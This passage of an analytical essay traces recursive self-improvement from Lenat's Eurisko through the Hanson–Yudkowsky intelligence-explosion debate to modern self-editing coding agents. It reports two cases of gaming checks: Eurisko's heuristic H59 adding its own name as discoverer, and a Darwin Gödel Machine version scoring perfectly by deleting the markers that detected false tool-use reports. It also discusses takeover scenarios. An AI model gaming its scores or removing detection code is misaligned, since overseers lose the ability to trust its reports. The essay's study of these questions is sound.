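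This is learning about how to learn, though it produced only two prohibitions here and took years to reach. Lenat's first attempts to turn the heuristics on one another gave terrible results, and he eventually worked out why. AM had defined its mathematical concepts as very short programs in Lisp, a language so close to mathematics that a small change to one of these programs often gave another meaningful concept. A heuristic consisted of two blocks of code, sometimes more than a page long, and a small change to a block nearly always broke it. Lenat and his colleagues split the blocks among dozens of specialised slots, and as the average piece shrank from 60 lines to 3, the same editing operations began to produce useful heuristics. Eurisko then added new kinds of slot itself, about one for every seven heuristics it found, but people had done most of the redesign that made the loop work.

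### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success was in a tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of up to 100 ships. The rules fill more than a hundred pages, and each ship involves about fifty choices. The game's designers had modelled the problem mathematically and concluded that about twenty giant ships would be best.

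Lenat added 146 units to Eurisko by hand to describe the game, and gave it a starting fleet of twenty large ships. The program altered the fleet, simulated a battle between two versions, and formed general rules that would have favoured the winner. It checked those rules against earlier battles and used the ones that held up to limit later changes. This took 1,300 hours of computing and, by Johnson's account, some 10,000 battles.

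Eurisko's final fleet had 96 ships, most of them small, slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle it lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and sank 5 of its opponent's 20. After four exchanges the opponent had one ship left and Eurisko had 46. Eurisko won the 1981 tournament in San Mateo, California, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before, and most of its opponents resigned early.

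Eurisko had found mainly loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 82 people became 10. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit did no harm. Lenat acknowledged that these were not insights into naval warfare. He thought the game suited the program because few people had explored its odd rules and a program without common sense had few preconceptions about what makes a good fleet.

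The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat told Johnson that the final version came out only a week or so before the event. He said the program could not have settled on a winning fleet that quickly in the first year. But it could now use what it had learned, including a general rule that the best design is usually close to an extreme but not at it. Its new fleet was fast and unarmoured, almost the opposite of the old one, and it won again. According to Lenat, the organisers then said they would discontinue the tournament if he won a third time, and he stayed away.

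The second win is the best evidence that Eurisko's learning compounded, since rules from the first search seem to have shortened the second. But the evidence is thin, because it rests on Lenat's own account of the timing, and he did not run the program without its learned rules for comparison.

The loop was not closed either, because every twelve hours or so Lenat went through the results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the win and the program 40, adding that neither could have won alone. He said the program had come up with all the innovative designs, while he had recognised some of them and caught errors that would have wasted a great deal of time. Yudkowsky's k suggests that the important question is what would have happened if Lenat had gone away for a year, but Lenat's paper does not report such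 a run.

### Where the self-editing broke down

Eurisko did less well in other fields. In about 500 hours on elementary mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts, of which 200 were interesting and 11 were valuable new heuristics. It found no powerful new rules specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suspected that great minds had already exhausted the subject, or that he had organised the mathematical knowledge too rigidly. Eurisko did better at chip design. After roughly ten times as much computing as the fleets had needed, it had found several useful devices, including one that computed two logical functions at once, but only about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting.

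Eurisko's work on its own code is the field most relevant to the stall-or-explode argument. Lenat gave the program units describing 200 common Lisp functions and about half of its own functions. It inferred from examples that one Lisp equality test was a faster but narrower version of another, and it went through its code swapping them. Some of the swaps improved the program, but most were useless or introduced bugs. Lenat had also written the control loop as units so that Eurisko could improve that too. Every attempt ended in bugs, which he attributed to the program's poor knowledge of programming and of how learning works (p. 66). In terms of Yudkowsky's five levels, Eurisko could rewrite some of its knowledge about how to find things out, but it never improved the machinery that used that knowledge.

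One of the first heuristics Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a worth score of 999. Lenat found that whenever a conjecture earned a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers (p. 90). This was hard to prevent, because the heuristics had access to all the code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually set aside a small part of the program that the rest could not modify. Another heuristic recommended deleting every heuristic that the machine had made. It was one of the first to be deleted, which ended the problem.

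Eurisko's scoring problem persists in later programs. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, counts Eurisko among the ancestors of current systems and says that they too need reliable internal checks to keep improving on their own. A program whose scores no longer track real progress will stall, however capable it is, because it can't tell good changes from bad ones.

### The missing code

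For decades nobody could check any of this, because Lenat did not release the program. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, a 2009 LessWrong post, complained that a supposed breakthrough nearly thirty years old had never been reproduced. It asked whether the results might be a case of Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. After half an hour with Lenat's papers, the post's writer still could not work out what the main loop looked like. In another copy of the discussion, *lets reimplement eurisko*, a reader said that Ken Haase had claimed improvements on Eurisko, that Yudkowsky disagreed, and that Haase's paper was vague.

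In November 2023 a Lisp programmer, White_Flame, searched for file names printed in Lenat's thesis and found his old files in SAILDART, an archive of a Stanford computer system. White_Flame's *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* explains that the files, which included AM, Eurisko and material on Traveller, were protected by a password until Lenat's death. Another user then got Eurisko running with almost no changes on Medley, a revived version of the Lisp system Lenat wrote it for. The Medley Interlisp Project's *2024 Medley Interlisp Annual Report* confirms in one line that it runs, and seveno4's *EURISKO* gives instructions for starting it.

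Neither reports a repeat of Lenat's results, but one is now possible. A modern computer could do his 1,300 hours of computing in a day or less. Someone could run the program for the equivalent of decades, without weeding its heuristics, and see whether it ever starts making progress again after it stalls. A failure to match Lenat's results would be harder to interpret, because the recovered files may not be the version that won. They come from his Stanford account, and he ran the Traveller work on Xerox machines.

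### Two readings of one stall

Eurisko got a little further than a compiler that speeds itself up once, and then it also stopped improving. Yudkowsky attributed this to a lack of insight, by which he meant knowledge that shortens a search.

Hanson answered that Yudkowsky should take seriously the lesson Lenat drew from Eurisko. Hanson described the lesson as "design is overrated, and AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little" (chapter 31, p. 226). Lenat acted on it by starting Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. If Lenat was right, no clever rewrite would have set off an intelligence explosion, because Eurisko needed far more facts rather than a better way of using the few it had.

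Lenat gave a somewhat different explanation in his 1983 paper. He blamed the program's design, specifically its representation, meaning the form in which it stored what it knew, and called a good representation even more necessary than the discovery of new heuristics. Ten years later, in a passage that Hanson quotes, Lenat and his colleague Ramanathan Guha dismissed work on architecture, implementation and representation as "empty" and said that content was the bottleneck. By then Lenat had changed his mind, or at least his emphasis. His later view deserves weight because he knew the program better than anyone. But the experiments he published fit his earlier view at least as well, since the heuristics began to improve when he changed how Eurisko stored them.

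Eurisko's stall can't settle the debate, because Yudkowsky expected any young AI to stall and Hanson expected no AI to explode. The stall is also less well documented than the debate implies. Lenat published no graph of Eurisko's ability over time, and its progress depended heavily on the field. In one run, the program gave the game Traveller its own agenda, ran out of things to try, and days later merged what was left into the agenda for games in general, but this was a stall in only one subject. Eurisko shows that a program can edit its own rules with some success without an intelligence explosion following. It is weak evidence about how a program that knows far more or is far better at programming would behave.

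### Language models as editors

Most of Eurisko's changes to ordinary programs failed because it altered Lisp code with little information about the code's purpose. Language models trained on large amounts of text and code can propose changes that usually make sense, so several groups have rebuilt Lenat's loop around them. The model edits a program, an automatic test scores the result, and the better versions become the starting points for further edits.

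FunSearch, a Google DeepMind program that searches for mathematical constructions, was an early example. Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025) made a version for working mathematicians, who only have to edit a short piece of Python and choose a language model from one of many suppliers. They tried it on three problems and found that it could learn in a variety of settings in combinatorics and number theory. FunSearch improves a candidate program but does not change the language model that proposes the improvements.

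AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, extended the method to longer programs and applied it to Google's own systems. DeepMind reported that a scheduling rule AlphaEvolve found for Google's data centres recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. In mathematics, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. AlphaEvolve relies on Google's Gemini models, and it made one matrix operation used in training Gemini 23 per cent faster, which shortened the training by 1 per cent.

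The last result does create a feedback loop, since cheaper training helps to produce the model that will propose the next edits. DeepMind called these gains moderate and said that each turn of the loop took months. A crude calculation shows that the loop is far from a chain reaction. If a 1 per cent saving pays for 1 per cent more searching, and that yields 1 per cent more savings, then k is about 0.01 and the loop adds only about 1 per cent to whatever people achieve without it. This calculation leaves out any improvement in the model's quality, which could matter far more than the cost of training it.

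### Agents that edit themselves

Jenny Zhang and colleagues at the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI built the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2025. It is closer to Eurisko than AlphaEvolve is, because it edits its own code, while AlphaEvolve improves other programs. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on programming problems.

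It starts with a simple coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, run commands and edit code. In each round the system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, has it modify its own code, tests the new version and adds it to the archive if it still works. Agents with mediocre scores stay in the archive because their descendants sometimes do better than those of the leader. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from open-source projects, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

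Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with the editing agent frozen in its first version, so that improvements could not help make further improvements, and it did worse. This experiment demonstrates a working loop more clearly than anything Lenat reported, because it compares the same search with and without the feedback. But the gains came from better tools, such as finer control over which part of a file the agent reads and edits, and from having the agent generate several solutions and choose among them. Human engineers had already built similar features into other coding agents. The language model and the procedure that managed the archive never changed.

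The system also had a problem like the one Lenat had with H59. In a side experiment, the researchers asked it to stop its agents from falsely reporting that they had run a tool. One version earned a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking code used to detect false reports. The researchers could see what had happened because they kept a record of every change.

Later in 2025 a group that included Schmidhuber introduced the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which changed how the search picks parent agents. An agent that scores well may have poor descendants, so the new system rates each agent by how its whole line of descent performs. In a comparison on 60 SWE-bench tasks, the starting agent solved 24, the best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 32 and the best from the Huxley version solved 34. The Huxley version used less than half the computing time, but its two-task lead could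 be luck.

In 2026, Zhang and others presented Hyperagents, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine. It combined the agent that does the work and the agent that proposes changes into a single program. The system could edit all of that program, including its method for improving itself. It added a lasting memory and a way to track its own performance, and both helped when the researchers moved it to new kinds of task. This is closer to what Lenat had wanted from his editable control loop, which Eurisko could not change without breaking. The underlying language model also stayed fixed in Hyperagents.

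| Program | What it edits | What stays fixed | Gain | Whether the gains continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | Concepts, heuristics, kinds of slot and a little of its own code | The protected core, and in practice the control loop | Two tournament wins, with Lenat's help | Ran out in some fields; no record over time |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs for a set task, including code for training Gemini | The models during a search, and the tests that people write | 1 per cent off Gemini's training time | One turn of the loop takes months |
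| Darwin Gödel Machine | The code of its own coding agent | The language model, the archive procedure and the tests | From 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench | Rose over 80 rounds, when the run ended |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The same | The language model, the search procedure and the tests | From 24 to 34 tasks out of 60 | Ended two tasks ahead of its predecessor |
| Hyperagents | The agent and the method that improves it | The language model | Better results in several fields besides coding | Some improvements carried over to new fields |

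None of these runs led to runaway improvement, and none was long enough to show where its gains would have levelled off. A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, so the expense limited it as much as any lack of further improvements. Test scores are also capped at 100 per cent, so an agent that goes from 20 to 50 per cent can make a gain of that size only once more. A curve that flattens near the top may therefore reflect the limits of the test rather than those of the self-improvement loop.

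The fixed model is the more serious limit, and there is some evidence for this. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the model their finished agent had evolved with by a newer one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its score on SWE-bench rose from 50 to nearly 60 per cent with no further editing. That gain was about a third of what 80 rounds of self-editing had achieved. Yudkowsky could say that these programs rewrite only the tools around the model, so their modest gains don't test his claim about a loop that also improves the intelligence doing the rewriting. The results also fit Lenat's later view fairly well, since the language model supplies the broad knowledge that Eurisko lacked, and with it most of the edits stopped being nonsense. Whether the gains continue once AI also does much of the work of building the next model depends on a larger loop, which the laboratories try to track with their measures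 of automated research.

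## Hanson's test: tools that improve tools

Hanson began the debate with a loop in which people use tools to improve other tools, rather than one in which a program improves its own code. He wrote that one type of tool "aids" another if people use it when they improve the other (Hanson and Yudkowsky, p. 3). Machinists, for example, use lathes to make better drills and drills to make better lathes. When such a circle is short and each tool helps the next a great deal, the whole set can improve quickly for a while, which Hanson called a storm of mutual improvement. He thought that most storms soon run out, and that no more than three in human history had been large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy substantially.

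He then asked readers to imagine being venture capitalists considering a business plan from a firm called UberTool. The firm has picked a set of tools that aid one another and plans to spend millions improving them together. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements to itself and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive, until its costs are low enough to let it enter and dominate most industries. The payoff would be so large that even a tiny chance of success would justify investing. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had that chance.

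Yudkowsky answered that the firm would need an innovation in the same class as animal brains, human brains, farming and industry, and added that farming was too low a standard. He would also distrust an UberTool that talked about discounted cash flows, because people who believed in such a plan wouldn't. His answer gives an investor an idea of how big the innovation must be, but no way to recognise one in advance.

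### Engelbart's laboratory

The next day (chapter 2, p. 6) Hanson offered a real case. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, proposed in a 1962 paper that computers could make people better at solving problems, including the problem of building better computer tools. He called his method bootstrapping, which according to *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (2002) meant building a tool, testing it while still inventing it, then refining it. The laboratory started by equipping its own staff, so they would develop the next tools faster. Bootstrapping also gave Engelbart quick results to show the military agencies that had been paying him since 1963. The Computer History Museum describes a wider ambition, for better working methods to speed up the search for still better ones, in organisations as well as in software. The museum puts the laboratory's staff at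 50 at its peak.

Hanson thought Engelbart had come closer than anyone else to carrying out UberTool's plan. Engelbart understood very early that computer tools could improve one another unusually fast, and he knew in some detail what those tools would look like. He also had a skilled team for many years. In 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse the public had seen, along with interactive text, video conferencing, email and hypertext, the linked pages that later became the web. Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world, and Hanson gave him credit for that. But Hanson asked what odds a reasonable observer in the 1960s should have given of it happening.

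Hanson wrote in *Friendly Teams* (2008), chapter 3 of the book, that Engelbart's team ended up displacing almost nothing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his staff dispersed. Charles Irby writes in *Doug Engelbart Introduction* that Engelbart worked from January 1977 to March 1984 at Tymshare, a computer-services company, and stayed on when the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas bought it, still promoting the kind of system he had built. Features his team had pioneered reached most people through other firms, first Xerox and then Apple.

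Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ideas, and that these insights usually build up across a large community of people who make and use the tools. A team of fifty could not supply them, however good its plan was. He therefore doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time and seen a demonstration of modern software. Hanson could think of small teams that had suddenly gained great power, but of none that had done it through tools that rapidly improved one another. He asked why anyone who would not expect this of UberTool should expect it of a small team of AI minds, or of a single one (p. 11).

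Engelbart's laboratory is only one case, and nobody in the debate had measured its productivity. Hanson wrote only that its tools "did not seem" to have made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. The laboratory also lost its funding, so it may have failed because the loop of tools improving tools was too weak or because the money stopped too soon. A weak loop is more likely, because a team whose tools had made it several times as productive as its rivals would presumably have had less trouble finding sponsors.

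### Why the mouse was not enough

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have taken over the world, but for a different reason. When Hanson listed factors that let one competitor dominate the rest, Yudkowsky asked him to add "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work (p. 15). He thought this was a large part of why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. Hanson was not sure he understood the term and did not see why AIs should build on their own successes any more than human teams with tools do (p. 17).

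Nine days later Yudkowsky roughly estimated that a computer might give its users a 10 per cent advantage on various problems, some of which concern computers. But a mouse does not design better mice, he argued, and people still have to do most of the work, so k, the number of further improvements that each improvement leads to, stays below 1 (pp. 155–156). He added that the outcome might have been different if every click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

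Hanson thought 10 per cent was absurdly low. He asked whether an office worker with a modern computer was really only 10 per cent more productive than one with the tools of 1950, even at making better computer tools (p. 159). Yudkowsky answered that he was counting only gains that people can reinvest in tools for making still better tools, which excludes office work. He accepted that programmers use programming languages to write better ones, but doubted that computer science would be far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

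In chapter 24 (pp. 166–174), Yudkowsky explained why he thought the reinvested part was so small. Engelbart had praised the ease of cutting and pasting text, compared with using a typewriter. Yudkowsky supposed that Engelbart had overestimated tenfold how much of the effort of writing goes into struggling with the typewriter, so that an expected gain of 20 per cent would become 2 per cent. Most of the effort, he argued, goes into thinking of good sentences and arguments, which a word processor leaves to the writer. He admitted that he was reading a great deal into one paper of Engelbart's.

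The gain shrinks again because a small team does little of the work it depends on. Engelbart's laboratory relied on other companies for chips and electricity and on the rest of the world for most new ideas. If a firm creates only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, a 50 per cent improvement in its own productivity raises its overall pace by half a per cent, far too little to outpace a world with a thousand times as many brains. The firm can keep this small advantage for itself or sell it to everyone. Yudkowsky did not think Engelbart would have done much better by making his own chips and generating his own power (p. 177), since using computers to make computers was too weak a feedback loop even then.

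The two explanations overlap more than the exchange suggests. Hanson said that good tools depend on insights from a large community, and Yudkowsky said that a small team gets nearly all its progress from outside. They disagreed about whether an AI could escape this dependence. Yudkowsky thought it could, if UberTool were itself a mind that could take over more and more of the outside world's thinking (p. 171). That AI would have to produce the thousands of small insights without the crowd of users that Hanson thought necessary.

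### Three futures for a 10 per cent tool

Suppose a team of toolmakers builds a tool that makes the team's work 10 per cent faster, then uses the extra speed only to improve that tool. The team now gets 10 per cent more done in the time that produced the original gain, so the next version makes it 11 per cent faster than it was with no tool. The version after that makes it 11.1 per cent faster, and the speedup levels off just above 11.1 per cent. Yudkowsky did the same calculation for a compiler that can improve its own code, where a first gain of 20 per cent levels off at 25 per cent (p. 154).

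Or the team might find a new improvement in each round, each half as large as the last. The gains are then 10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on, and the team ends up about 21 per cent faster than it started.

A runaway requires every round to make the team another 10 per cent faster. If the first round takes a year, the second takes about eleven months and the third about ten. Any number of rounds fits into eleven years, so the calculated speed grows without limit within that time.

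| What each round adds | Speed after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slightly better version of the same tool | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| A new improvement half as large as the last | 1.10 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| A new improvement of 10 per cent | 1.10 | 1.61 | 2.59 | No limit, within eleven years |

All three teams look the same after one round. An investor who knew only that UberTool's first tool had made its staff 10 per cent faster could not tell which team the firm would resemble. The investor would also need to know whether later rounds sped up the work as much as the first.

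The runaway case also assumes that the tool speeds up everything the team does. If it helps with only a tenth of the work, then even cutting the time for that tenth to zero makes the team just 11 per cent faster. Later versions of the tool can't improve on that unless they also help with the other nine-tenths.

### The Intel question

Yudkowsky proposed a way to distinguish strong from weak feedback in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), which became chapter 41 of the book. He imagined a friend who spends nearly all his income but buys a $100 bond every year. If the friend finds $10,000, his later income hardly changes, because he still buys one bond a year. If he instead habitually invests half of any money he finds, the same $10,000 raises his income from then on. The test of a feedback loop is therefore to add to what it has accumulated and see whether growth speeds up.

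He applied this to Moore's Law, because a reader named Tim Tyler had argued that it was already recursive, since chip engineers use computers. Yudkowsky asked how much the next generation of chips would slow down if Intel's engineers had only computers from 1998, then ten years old. He also asked how much progress would speed up if they received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, which they could use but not open to learn how they were made. He guessed that neither would make much difference, and that the doubling time would go from eighteen months to seventeen or nineteen (pp. 318–319). At that doubling time, computing power grows roughly a hundredfold in ten years, so he was guessing that a hundredfold change in the engineers' computers would alter their pace by about 6 per cent.

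To contrast this with engineers who only use computers, he imagined that the engineers and everyone else in the economy were software running on the chips the engineers designed. Chips from six doublings ahead would then make the engineers think 64 times as fast, and progress would speed up 64-fold by an outside clock. He called the scenario unrealistic and not even very interesting, because the minds in it are faster but not smarter.

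Yudkowsky did not work at Intel and invited correction from anyone who did. A reader called GenericThinker objected that chips had become too complex to design and simulate on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines, and that the extra cost would still be a tiny part of its income. He conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technology might be an obstacle. Another reader thought the main difficulty was making smaller circuits work reliably. Nobody from Intel settled the matter, so the answer of "not much" is an outsider's guess.

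Tyler said he had not used the words Yudkowsky attributed to him, but he accepted the position. He too expected little change from the swap, and called it "the wrong sum" because he was interested in how improvements build up over many generations. His objection has some merit, because giving the engineers older computers for a while is a much smaller change than removing every contribution computers have ever made to chip design, and the effects could be very different.

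Yudkowsky had said that the question was whether more or less computing power would "tremendously" change Intel's progress or have "only small fractional effects" (p. 327). Hanson objected that he did not know how Yudkowsky distinguished the two, and that even a definition that worked in a very simple model might not apply to realistic ones (p. 328). The chapter ends there, without a definition from Yudkowsky.

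Economists have a standard way to put such a relation on a scale. Let *s* be computing power, and suppose that the rate at which chips improve rises with the designers' own computing power raised to some power *e*:

ds/dt = g · s · s^e

Here *g* is the present growth rate, about 0.46 a year for an eighteen-month doubling. If *e* is 0, the engineers' computers make no difference, and growth follows ordinary Moore's Law. If *e* is 1, a hundredfold increase in computing power makes progress a hundred times as fast, as it would if the engineers themselves ran on the chips they design. Yudkowsky's guess about Intel implies an *e* of about 0.012. For any *e* above 0, the equation reaches infinity after 1/(g · e) years, a little over two years when *e* is 1 and about 180 years when it is 0.012.

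No value of *e* marks a natural boundary between the two, which supports Hanson's complaint. But the difference between two years and 180 years is large enough to matter, so Yudkowsky's distinction is still usable as a matter of degree. The calculation favors the runaway case because it assumes that improvements never get harder to find.

### The question put to an AI laboratory

Neither man wrote a version of the test for an AI company, but the Intel question is easy to adapt. The new question is how much slower a laboratory's progress would be without its own AI models, if its staff, budget and computing hardware stayed the same. A small slowdown would mean that the laboratory, like Engelbart, had useful tools but a weak feedback loop. A large slowdown would mean that its models were doing much of the work of producing their successors.

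A numerical answer, unlike "tremendous", can be converted into an estimate of k. A loop with k below 1 multiplies what people achieve by 1/(1 − k), so removing the loop cuts progress by a fraction k. A laboratory that would be 10 per cent slower without its models has a k of about 0.1, and one that would run at half speed has a k of about 0.5. This is an inference from Yudkowsky's analogy, and it treats k as constant when it may well be changing, so repeated answers are more useful than a single one. If the slowdown were 10 per cent for one generation of models, 30 for the next and 60 for the one after, k would be rising towards 1, even though the laboratory was still far from a runaway at each point.

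"Progress" has to mean progress towards a better model. Programmers who write code twice as fast with AI may gain little if they spend most of the week waiting for experiments to finish, just as Engelbart's writers still had to think of their sentences. The test should also give the laboratory time to adapt, as Yudkowsky did when he let Intel link old computers together. If the models disappeared overnight, work would be chaotic for a while because people had organised it around them, but that disruption would not measure the strength of the loop.

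The laboratory might also adapt by renting a rival's model. If it could work nearly as fast with a model anyone can buy, its own models would give it almost no lead, however much AI was speeding up its research. Hanson's view is therefore compatible with a large slowdown, as long as competitors have tools about as good. A laboratory that slowed down greatly even with the best models on sale would count against his view, because that laboratory would have what UberTool wanted, tools that speed up its own toolmakers and nobody else's.

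Yudkowsky's sealed boxes from 2018 have a rough equivalent too. Researchers at a laboratory can often use a new model before customers can, and managers could compare the pace of research before and after the researchers start using it. The managers would have to allow for new staff and hardware arriving at the same time, which is the main difficulty in measuring AI's contribution to AI research from the outside.

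## Better design or more knowledge

A laboratory that speeds up its own research with AI gets far ahead only if it makes discoveries its rivals lack, and how much those discoveries help depends on what makes a mind capable. Suppose AI systems must become a thousand times more capable to overtake people. If ten design insights are enough, each doubling ability, a team that alone holds two is four times as capable as its rivals. If the same gain takes ten thousand small pieces of knowledge and technique, each adding about 0.07 per cent, a team with thirty pieces its rivals lack is 2 per cent ahead. In 2011 Hanson described competition much like this second case, with each team holding thirty insights that the others lack (p. 486).

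This is why he reduced the question of locality to whether minds get their capability more from architecture or from content. The dispute is useful to observers because evidence about it can appear long before any takeoff.

### Cyc and its labels

Hanson's main example of the content approach was Cyc, Lenat's hand-entered database of common-sense knowledge. Its staff write each fact in a formal language, so "Bob works as an engineer" becomes a link between the entries for Bob and engineers. A program draws conclusions from long chains of such links. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 LessWrong scorecard of the debate, the company behind Cyc claims 25 million of these basic statements.

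Lenat's Cyc project aimed to enter enough facts that the system could ask questions, read and learn for itself. Defending Cyc in chapter 31 of Hanson and Yudkowsky (pp. 225–230), Hanson complained that AI researchers had been too comfortable starting every project from scratch. He also made a testable prediction that, if knowing a lot mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would translate Cyc's facts into their own formats, since no other source came close in size and scope. He wrote that if architecture is overrated, fooms that depend on it are less plausible.

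Yudkowsky thought Cyc's facts were labels that looked like knowledge only because people could read them. He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random string and seeing what the program could still do. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would play just as well. Cyc might still be able to count, but its entry for Paris would connect only to other meaningless strings. He said he would fear Cyc no more than a dictionary, even if a million programmers worked on it with a computer the size of the moon.

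Hanson answered that replacing every word a person speaks or hears with a random one would ruin that person's conversation too, so the test was a poor measure of the knowledge needed for conversation. He thought researchers should begin with whichever weak ability was most likely to lead to stronger ones, which might or might not be answering encyclopedia questions.

By 2011 Yudkowsky was citing Cyc as evidence against Hanson, because Lenat had given it a great deal of knowledge and it had not taken off (p. 474). Hanson replied that nobody had ever known how much knowledge would be enough. He soon conceded that Cyc still did not learn fast, and that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format (p. 497). On the scorecard, this point goes to Yudkowsky, since no leading AI system has needed Cyc's facts. Cyc's failure is strong evidence against entering knowledge by hand, but much weaker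 evidence about whether a system that gathers its own knowledge needs a little or a lot.

### The better city in the desert

Hanson doubted great insights into design because he thought a mind resembles a city. In chapter 32 (pp. 231–234), a post from February 2010, he noted that the land in and around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, mostly because of how the people there had organised themselves. Nobody understands in depth why this works. He then imagined geniuses who discover a mathematical theory of cities, design a perfect one, earn trillions from it and spend the money on conquering the world. Nobody worries about this, he wrote, because nobody believes in such a theory. He thought that minds, like cities, work well when many details are right, and that their parts depend on one another in ways too intricate for anyone to redesign all at once. A year later he added that few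 people would move to a better-planned city built in the desert (p. 446).

Yudkowsky replied that intelligence is more like a car, a machine with a definite function (p. 487). People also stay away from the desert city mainly because other people are not there yet, however good the street plan is, and a new program would not have this problem. A programmer can copy a whole program in minutes, test a redesign and easily discard it. The city comparison is more convincing about the tangle of dependent parts, which is familiar to programmers who have inherited large old systems.

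### What chimpanzees lack

Yudkowsky's best evidence for design came from chimpanzees. They share about 95 per cent of human DNA, and their brains have nearly the same areas as ours, though some are smaller. He argued that the five million years since the two lines split were too short for evolution to build complex new machinery (pp. 447–448). Yet chimpanzees take no part in science or the economy. They have plenty of content of their own, such as how to draw ants out of a nest with a stick, but it does not make up the difference. He had also used chimpanzees to argue against Cyc, which he considered far less sophisticated than a chimpanzee's mind. A trainer can teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "is capital of" and "France", but cannot explain to it that Paris is the capital of France.

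Hanson accepted that something important had changed in humans, but he thought its effect was to let them pass on what they learned. In his view, language allowed knowledge to build up for a million years, and this accumulated knowledge makes people powerful. He argued that if a group of humans with somewhat better brains lived alone in a forest, the rest of us would still outcompete them (p. 449). He said chimpanzees don't do even simple jobs because, like most animals, they are unwilling to take orders. Yudkowsky mentioned Kanzi, an ape who picked up symbols by watching researchers teach his mother but never became a scientist (p. 455).

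Hanson's account fits the fact that the change did not immediately let humans support a larger population. It only raised the rate at which their numbers could grow, as one would expect if its main effect was to spread discoveries (p. 497). But he had to grant that a small inherited difference had once had enormous consequences, so the debate turned to how many more such differences remain. If the gain came from language, an AI that can read already has it, and there is no particular reason to expect another gain of that size. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, later asked Hanson what would change his mind, and its notes in *Conversation with Robin Hanson* list evidence of important architectural differences between the brains of humans and other primates.

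### Ten insights or thousands

At Jane Street in 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the pioneers of farming and industry had. Yudkowsky estimated that the field needed "about ten more insights" to reach human-level AI (p. 445). He started from one advance he knew well, Judea Pearl's mathematics of cause and effect, and guessed from an encyclopedia of cognitive science how many others of that size were missing. He was sure the number was more than one and less than a thousand, and thought it was probably under a hundred.

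He also argued that the brain's design has to be fairly simple. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, and he took at least 90 per cent of that to be junk, which leaves at most 75 megabytes for the whole body. This limits the complexity of the inborn design but not what a brain learns afterwards, so Hanson could accept the figure and still hold that ability comes mostly from content.

Hanson said the basement scenario needed a whole series of powerful insights, and Yudkowsky answered that one or two might do (p. 450). Hanson found it incredible that a single insight could let a machine that hardly knows anything outcompete the rest of the world. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would not stay ignorant, because it could read the internet and quickly absorb what people had taken centuries to write (pp. 453–454). He thought a good enough design could collect the content it needed at great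 speed, and he described learning and the scientific method as master tricks for producing content. Hanson countered that science had needed enough people communicating with one another, but no change to anyone's brain (p. 496).

Hanson conceded one case in which content could arrive all at once. A brain emulation is useless until it is nearly perfect, and then it has all the content of the original brain. If computing were already cheap by then, the first team to succeed could run many copies before anyone else had one (pp. 461–463). He thought this unlikely because he expected computing to still be expensive when scanning and modelling were ready. The concession matters because his argument against a sudden lead assumes that content accumulates slowly.

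A few days after the debate, in chapter 59, Hanson reduced the dispute to the question of how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. He said the speed of computer chips did not count, because every team has it, and neither did the ease of editing code. He relied on studies of innovation, which find that most value comes from many small improvements, and on older AI researchers, who told him that new architectures usually rearrange old ones. He also thought that most recent successes, such as IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, had come from cheaper hardware and the combination of many small contributions.

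The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson said this probably meant little, since contrarians usually win such debates. In 2013 he argued that dozens of factors behind growth had come and gone over the last few million years, while the overall rate had jumped only three times. He therefore thought that one more factor, an AI's ability to redesign its own mind, was unlikely to cause a fourth jump (p. 503). Yudkowsky had already complained that anyone can choose a comparison that suits their own conclusion (p. 499).

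### Go without human games

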